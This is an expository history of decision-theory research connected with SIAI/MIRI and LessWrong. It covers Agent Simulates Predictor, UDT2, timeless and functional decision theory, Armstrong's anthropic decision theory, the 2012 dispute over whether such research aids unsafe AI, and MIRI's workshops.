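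So the agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor did. Whatever the result, the agent treats it as a settled mathematical fact that doesn't depend on its own choice. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't follow the simulation, but it knows that an agent of this kind will simulate it, treat the result as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A program whose only instruction is "return 1" would be easy to predict and would get $1,000,000.

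Slepnev turned this into a problem about proofs. The agent checks all proofs up to length M, and the predictor checks all proofs up to a much smaller length N. In return, the predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate me, so it will prove that the opaque box contains some amount, X.
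2. It will therefore prove that taking one box yields X and taking both yields X + 1,000.
3. It would take one box only if it had also proved a higher payoff for doing so, which would contradict what it proved in step 2.
4. Its proof system is consistent, so it will take both.

This argument is short enough to fit within N. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post by Patrick LaVictoire, works through a very similar model and compares it with one in which the agent succeeds. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, a standard set theory that is stronger and can prove that PA is sound. In both models, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it can't prove anything about the agent.

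| | The predictor searches | The agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All proofs in PA | Proofs in ZFC up to length N | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | Proofs in ZFC up to length N | All proofs in PA | Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |

The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. With the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor will foresee one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. It can't prove that any action yields $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

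With the axioms swapped, the agent can find out what the predictor did but can't prove that the predictor is reliable. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and take both. If the box were empty, the agent would take both for the $1,000. The predictor sees that the agent would take both either way. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* shows the same pair of results for agents with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever stop, so the particular limits on proof length don't cause the failure.

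The agent's proofs also have the fault described above. A commenter on LaVictoire's post worried that the losing agent proves that taking one box would yield $0, but not that it would yield $1,000,000. The theorem is true because the agent never takes one box. But if the predictor could see that an agent was going to take one box, that agent would find the box full.

### Is it a fair problem?

Some readers thought the problem was underspecified because it had no rule for what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. That is a reasonable complaint about the informal version, but adding a rule fixes it. LaVictoire's predictor leaves the box empty in that case, and his agent still loses. In Slepnev's version the predictor does find a proof, so the missing rule doesn't affect the result.

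The extra axiom is harder to defend. A commenter called the predictor's "epistemic advantage" unfair and noted that if the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor's consistency, both systems would be inconsistent. Only one of them can have the advantage, and LaVictoire's comparison shows that the outcome depends on which one has it. Another commenter, on his post, said that an agent that doesn't know whether the predictor's reasoning is consistent may be right to take both boxes.

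*Decision Theories*, a 2012 primer on LessWrong, argues that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on which action the predictor foresees, not on how the agent arrived at it. ASP only partly meets this standard, because it rewards agents for being easy to predict as well as for what they do. If two agents would both take one box, but the predictor can prove this about only one of them, the other finds the box empty. People were still debating the issue years later, and LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a post by Chris Leong from about 2018 that asks whether the problem is fair.

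But easily predicted agents have an advantage in less contrived situations too. In a thread under his *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Slepnev described a game in which two players each write down a demand for part of $10. If the demands add up to more than $10, neither gets anything. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. A human playing against a superintelligence can just demand $9, knowing that the other player will foresee this and settle for $1. Slepnev called this "the stupid winner paradox". Like the baron in Yudkowsky's blackmail problem, the human faces an opponent who takes his tactic as fixed, in this case because the human is too simple to do anything else.

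Another reader of Slepnev's 2011 post said that ASP confuses a strategy with a decision theory. In this reader's framework, a strategy specifies what to do after each observation, and a decision theory picks the strategy. The predictor is part of the world, and the world is allowed to respond only to the strategy. The reader therefore considered the problem ill-posed, because its predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory. This argument avoids the problem by definition. If other people can read an agent's code, they can see how it chooses as well as what it chooses, and they can act on that knowledge.

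Nesov raised a more fundamental objection in the 2010 thread. He said that a predictor whose answer doesn't depend on the agent's decision is in effect a rock, that the problem stipulates a two-boxing rock, and that the agent does the best it can with that rock. Drescher agreed that the prediction doesn't "depend" on the decision in UDT's sense, but he questioned whether that is the right sense to use when making decisions, and he said that UDT's own verdict couldn't settle this. Drescher's position seems stronger. The predictor leaves the box empty because of how the agent reasons, and it would have filled the box for an agent that reasoned differently.

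### Attempts at a solution

A reader in the 2010 thread suggested that if simulating the predictor leads to an empty box, the agent should decide without simulating it. Slepnev replied that the difficulty was finding a general theory that would do this automatically, and that existing versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". The same reader asked whether the agent could simulate the predictor and take one box anyway, as it pays up in counterfactual mugging. Slepnev answered that the current versions wouldn't find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to predict one-boxing, because the agent doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power.

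When the problem appeared on LessWrong the following year, a commenter proposed letting proofs refer to their own length. Both the agent and the predictor could then prove that acting on any very long proof yields at most $1,000, and the agent would act on a short proof that yields $1,000,000. Someone in the thread pointed out that finding the long proof does harm only if the agent uses it, so an agent that ignored it would do well, but existing versions of the theory had no way to do this. Slepnev said he would like a theory that did such things automatically when needed, but his own didn't. Nesov similarly suggested an agent that decides quickly so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Slepnev thought this might lead to a good solution but didn't know how to formalize it.

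When Slepnev published ASP, he mentioned that Dai had a tentative new theory that solved it. This was presumably UDT2, which Timelines says Dai proposed to the list in 2011. Slepnev described the idea publicly in 2013, and Dai did in 2014. In outline, the agent thinks briefly, then chooses a program to do the rest of its thinking. In ASP, it would choose a program that takes one box whatever it later finds out. If the predictor can follow that short first stage, it fills the box.

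Under UDT, the agent doesn't update on what it observes, but it still updates on mathematical facts that it works out, including the result of simulating the predictor. UDT2 extends UDT's approach by adding a first stage in which the agent settles its plan before it works out too many of these facts. This limit is hard to set. If the first stage is too long, the agent will already have simulated the predictor and will choose a program that takes both boxes. If it is too short, the agent may hand over to a bad program because it hasn't yet understood the problem. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from about 2017, takes a similar approach, with a quick early choice of policy and more thinking afterwards, and it has to set the same limit.

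In 2023 Dai returned to the 2010 thread to answer Nesov's comment about the rock, and wrote that ASP was definitely still an open problem. He said the seemingly obvious lesson was to "be logically updateless", but that nobody knew how to do that without running into other difficulties.

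## What became of this work at the institute

Most of the people who worked on these problems were unpaid. Nesov wrote on LessWrong in 2010 that SIAI did not fund him. In the same discussion, someone pointed out that Dai, who had built most successfully on Yudkowsky's ideas, was not an employee either, and that SIAI had not prompted his interest in the subject.

SIAI paid for a little of the work. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed SIAI staff, including Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme. Murray added in a comment on the interview notes that the fellows had been "formalizing and Revising Updateless Decision Theory". The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and SIAI spent around $500,000 a year in total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 but was busy writing two books on rationality. The fellows' programme was to end that March,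 and a "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it. Nothing in the notes connects the fellows' work with the workshop.

SIAI also appointed research associates. Dai thought the decision theory discussions on LessWrong had created a pool of interested people, some of whom became associates. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced four more, including Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student who listed decision theory among her interests.

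### The papers by Yudkowsky and Armstrong

Yudkowsky's paper *Timeless Decision Theory* came out in the same year as the workshop. It addresses a question Nozick asked people who take one box, which is how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where an act is only a bad sign. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, which gives them some protection against the abscesses. The example has the same structure as Skyrms's Eggs Benedict.

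Yudkowsky finds a difference between Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem that even a causal decision theorist should accept. Before the predictor acts, a causal agent would bind itself to take one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the million dollars in the box. The same agent has no reason to bind itself to avoid gum.

The paper also discusses Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see a large number in the second box and win the million if it is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected you to take that box alone. Gardner thought it obvious that an act of will can't make a number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says nothing can change your decision either, since you will only ever make one. He wants decision theorists to say that a decision "determines" outcomes rather than "changes" them. This explains how a choice can matter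 in a deterministic world, but it doesn't answer Drescher's objection, which was about how to tell which mathematical facts a decision determines.

A LessWrong reader complained that the paper was 111 pages long, put off its formal statement of the theory and apparently never returned to it. Someone defending SIAI's research on the site reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision theory work a major advance, but that he was frustrated that SIAI had not done more to communicate it to academics.

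The paper's table of contents lists no acknowledgements and no section on blackmail. Its references include Drescher's book but nothing by Dai. Much of the theory must be older than the workshop, since Dai complained in August 2009 that Yudkowsky had not published it.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, first released in 2011, owes more to UDT. It deals with puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. How likely should she think heads is when she wakes? Some philosophers say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up. Others say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

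Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question by asking what Beauty should do. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice at both tails awakenings. If she cares about her total winnings, she loses £x on heads and gains £2(1 − x) on tails by buying, so she should buy whenever x is below 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, she gains only £(1 − x) on tails, and the limit falls to 1/2. Her bets can therefore match either camp's probability, depending on what she values.

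Armstrong calls his theory "nothing but the Anthropic version" of UDT and its successor, functional decision theory. He extends it to non-identical agents through "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how the agents' decisions are connected that come true if both agents hold them. Several such beliefs may be available, and the agents may prefer different ones. Armstrong says this raises the issue of negotiation, which he leaves aside. The baron and the countess had the same difficulty, since each wanted a different commitment to stand.

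The 2017 version thanks MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong, among others, but doesn't mention the workshop. When Armstrong introduced the paper online, he thanked Dai, Yudkowsky and seven other people. The three men evidently kept in touch about this kind of problem, though they could have done so through LessWrong without ever meeting.

### The dispute over openness

SIAI told Karnofsky in 2011 that it was wary of publishing anything generally useful for building AI, because it wanted safe AI to arrive before unsafe AI. Around 2012, Dai raised the same worry about decision theory, writing on LessWrong that he had mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. Nesov disagreed, and they argued about it at length.

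Dai thought that even if decision theory were completely solved, building a safe AI would require solving so many other problems that the chance of success was tiny. He saw more hope in first making people smarter or copying human brains into computers (whole brain emulation), so that those people or emulations could then work on safe AI. On this view, research on decision theory does harm if it makes unsafe AI even slightly more likely to arrive before the smarter people or emulations do.

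Dai also thought an unsafe AI might need a good decision theory to work. For example, he expected AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal learning agent, to fail because its decision theory was wrong. People trying to build practical versions didn't seem to have noticed. He and his colleagues were a large share of the people working on decision theory for AI, so it might make a real difference if they stopped. He wanted only a pause, until emulation or smarter people arrived, and he considered ethics and the study of philosophical method safe to work on in the meantime.

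Nesov replied that decision theory can't be separated from the theory of safe AI. He said that thinking about decisions had helped clarify what beliefs and observations are, and where in an agent to look for its preferences. He argued that "we lose automatically" if everyone stops this work, because a safe AI would need to know what people prefer.

He also argued that research could raise the danger in the next few years and still lower it overall. He reasoned that a working safe AI would be a lasting solution, whereas surviving another decade without a catastrophe doesn't rule out one later. Nesov recalled putting the risk of never solving the problem at about 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation, and 97% if they didn't.

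He also didn't expect emulation to help much. Emulated safety researchers could do thousands of years of thinking, but so could emulated researchers building unsafe AI. Dai answered that this would at least be a fairer race. Safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so its builders would need a big lead today, but a group that gained control of emulation with only a small lead could then take its time. Nesov thought such a group might rush ahead anyway, out of "natural stupidity".

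Nesov and Dai agreed on more than it seems. Nesov accepted that it would be right to sacrifice a tiny chance of success now for a substantial one after emulation, but he thought both chances were tiny. Dai limited his claim about unsafe AI to certain designs, such as those not modelled on the brain.

They also considered working in secret. Nesov thought secrecy might become necessary later, but the group's ideas were still too weak to be dangerous. Dai said secrets are hard to keep and that secrecy would remove much of the benefit. Nesov's point weakens Dai's case for stopping, but it also suggests that the research was still far from helping anyone build a safe AI.

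Dai noticed that SIAI was by then encouraging associates to publish and had released a list of open problems. He asked why nobody had raised the dangers when they discussed publishing papers on UDT. SIAI's side replied that open work had benefits as well as drawbacks and promised to return to the matter. When Dai later agreed to attend a MIRI workshop, a reader asked whether he was worried that he would add to the dangers. He said that he was human, had conflicting motivations, and was curious where the participants would take decision theory.

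### The workshops from 2012

In November 2012, SIAI brought Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász to its Berkeley headquarters for a week. The institute said it mainly wanted to test ideas about the best team size and find out whether the problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result in a week, but the participants thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers.

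Their subject was self-reference in logic. Ideally, a self-modifying AI could prove that its next version was trustworthy, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle if both versions use the same proof system. A related result by Alfred Tarski shows that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". The group got around Tarski's result by assigning probabilities to sentences instead of calling them true or false. MIRI (2013) said this was apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for a system to reason about itself. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but not how to compute them.

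MIRI went on to hold a long series of workshops, including one on decision theory in September 2013.

| | March 2010 | November 2012 | September 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Probably a day or a weekend | A week | A week |
| Participants | Yudkowsky, Dai, Armstrong and perhaps others | Four, including Yudkowsky | Eleven, including Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher and Slepnev |
| Subject | Decision theory, including blackmail | Self-reference in logic | Open problems in decision theory |
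| Known results | Armstrong's posts on blackmail | A draft paper on truth and probability | Progress on formalizing UDT, and new test problems |

*Research Workshops*, MIRI's list of its own workshops, runs from November 2012 to July 2018 and leaves out the 2010 meeting. The list covers a series that MIRI began numbering only after the November 2012 workshop, which it described as "what we now call" its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The omission therefore doesn't cast doubt on the 2010 meeting.

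The September 2013 workshop comes closest to a sequel because it brought Yudkowsky and Dai together with two of the main contributors to the mailing list, but MIRI doesn't describe it as a sequel. The participants built on work from a three-week workshop that April, which had led to a paper on how programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other. Slepnev had originally devised his proof-searching agent to achieve this kind of cooperation. MIRI held three introductory workshops on decision theory in 2015, and a workshop in August 2016 focused on how to reason about what would follow if a calculation had a different result.

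By 2015 decision theory was an official part of MIRI's research. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argued that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human interests requires studying decision theory, and that the two standard theories can't describe an ideal decision procedure for such systems to approximate. They picked out two recent ideas as promising: choosing whole policies, which Dai had proposed just before the 2010 workshop, and reasoning about logically impossible alternatives.

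### Functional decision theory

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) to academic philosophers. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its decision function, the rule that turns its situation into a choice, gave each possible answer. This is TDT's idea of choosing the result of a calculation wherever it occurs. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI says Yudkowsky and Soares also meant to adopt UDT's approach of not updating, so an FDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

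Even people at MIRI used the name FDT differently. Demski says in the same conversation that FDT may or may not update, and that the version that updates is basically TDT. Scott Garrabrant separates three questions: whether you think of yourself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether you evaluate options causally or by what they are evidence for, and whether you update. He thinks FDT is mostly about the first.

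Dai is not one of the paper's authors. Soares recalls that Dai declined to be listed partly because he disagreed with its emphasis on causal diagrams. Dai hoped an agent could instead treat its own output as uncertain and work out what each possible output would be evidence for.

The best-known criticism comes from Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he says he recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He objects first to the choices FDT recommends. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

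His example requires a blackmailer who almost never misjudges people. Suppose blackmailers threaten only people they expect to pay, and misjudge a fraction e of people. If exposure would cost you $1,000,000, a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 × e on average, and a policy of paying loses $1 × (1 − e). Refusing is better only if blackmailers misjudge fewer than about one person in a million. Otherwise, under FDT you should also pay the dollar. The countess has less to lose from exposure relative to the price, so refusing is better for her as long as the error rate is below about 9%.

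Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. They may face fewer threats over a lifetime, but once a threat has arrived, the agent who pays is better off. He also describes a man who would be miserable with children but would still rather exist than not. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position would have no children and a better life. To make an agent resist blackmail, Schwarz suggests giving a CDT agent enough pride to prefer ruin to paying.

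A commenter replied that if predictors are perfect, the situations in which FDT does worse can't occur, because nobody would blackmail an agent that was certain to refuse. If predictors sometimes err, these situations occur but are rare. In the case about children, a perfect link between father and son leads to an endless chain of miserable ancestors, each with the same reason to have a child. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but thought it fairer to test how well a theory does in each situation, however it came about. He saw no sense in which FDT does better in the case about children. The same disagreement arises over counterfactual mugging.

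Another defender said that when you seem to be facing a blackmailer, you may be only a hypothetical version of yourself that the blackmailer is considering, and your refusal helps prevent the threat from ever being made. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and saw no argument that the point mattered to rational choice.

Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. FDT relies on counterpossibles, since applying it means working out what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output it doesn't give. So it needs a way around the problem Slepnev's agent faced, which is that a false statement implies anything. Schwarz says Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question but don't answer it. Drescher had raised much the same question about TDT in February 2010.

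### Where the research stands

Some people doubt that AI developers need to settle any of this. In a LessWrong discussion about fifteen years after the workshop, someone asked why SIAI had thought it must find the right decision theory in advance, when a self-improving AI could presumably notice and fix the flaws in its own.

Participants quoted an answer Yudkowsky had given in a 2018 debate with Michael Cohen. In his example, two agents must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. An agent using FDT could predictably reject anything less than $9.99, and a causal agent would give in. The causal agent wouldn't fix this by building a better successor, because the other agent has already settled on its demand by predicting it, and the causal agent sees no way for the successor's design to affect that demand. Cohen replied that the first powerful AI could prevent any such rival from appearing.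 Yudkowsky accepted that a first AI restricted to a limited task could probably use CDT, but said its designers should understand the better theory to know what restrictions it needed.

Dai took a different position in the later discussion, arguing that any decision theory people devise may have flaws for others to exploit. He would therefore prefer an AI to focus on doing philosophy well and work out decision theory for itself. He fears that it would do this badly, for example by simulating a rival for too long and so giving the rival a reason to commit to a harsh demand. Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2012, saying that if you don't know how to solve a philosophical problem, you can't reliably claim that your program will.

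MIRI's list of workshops has no entries after July 2018, but others have kept working on the subject. Posts that cite the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* include two from July 2026, "Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as 'commitment theory'" and "Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics". In that exchange, from about 2021, Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about these questions agreed that you control the policy of agents sufficiently like you. He considered the other main questions, including whether to update, still open. A participant in the later discussion thought the research had been worth trying when MIRI began it, in case the answers proved straightforward. He thought they had not so far, and doubted that more thought would bring quick breakthroughs.
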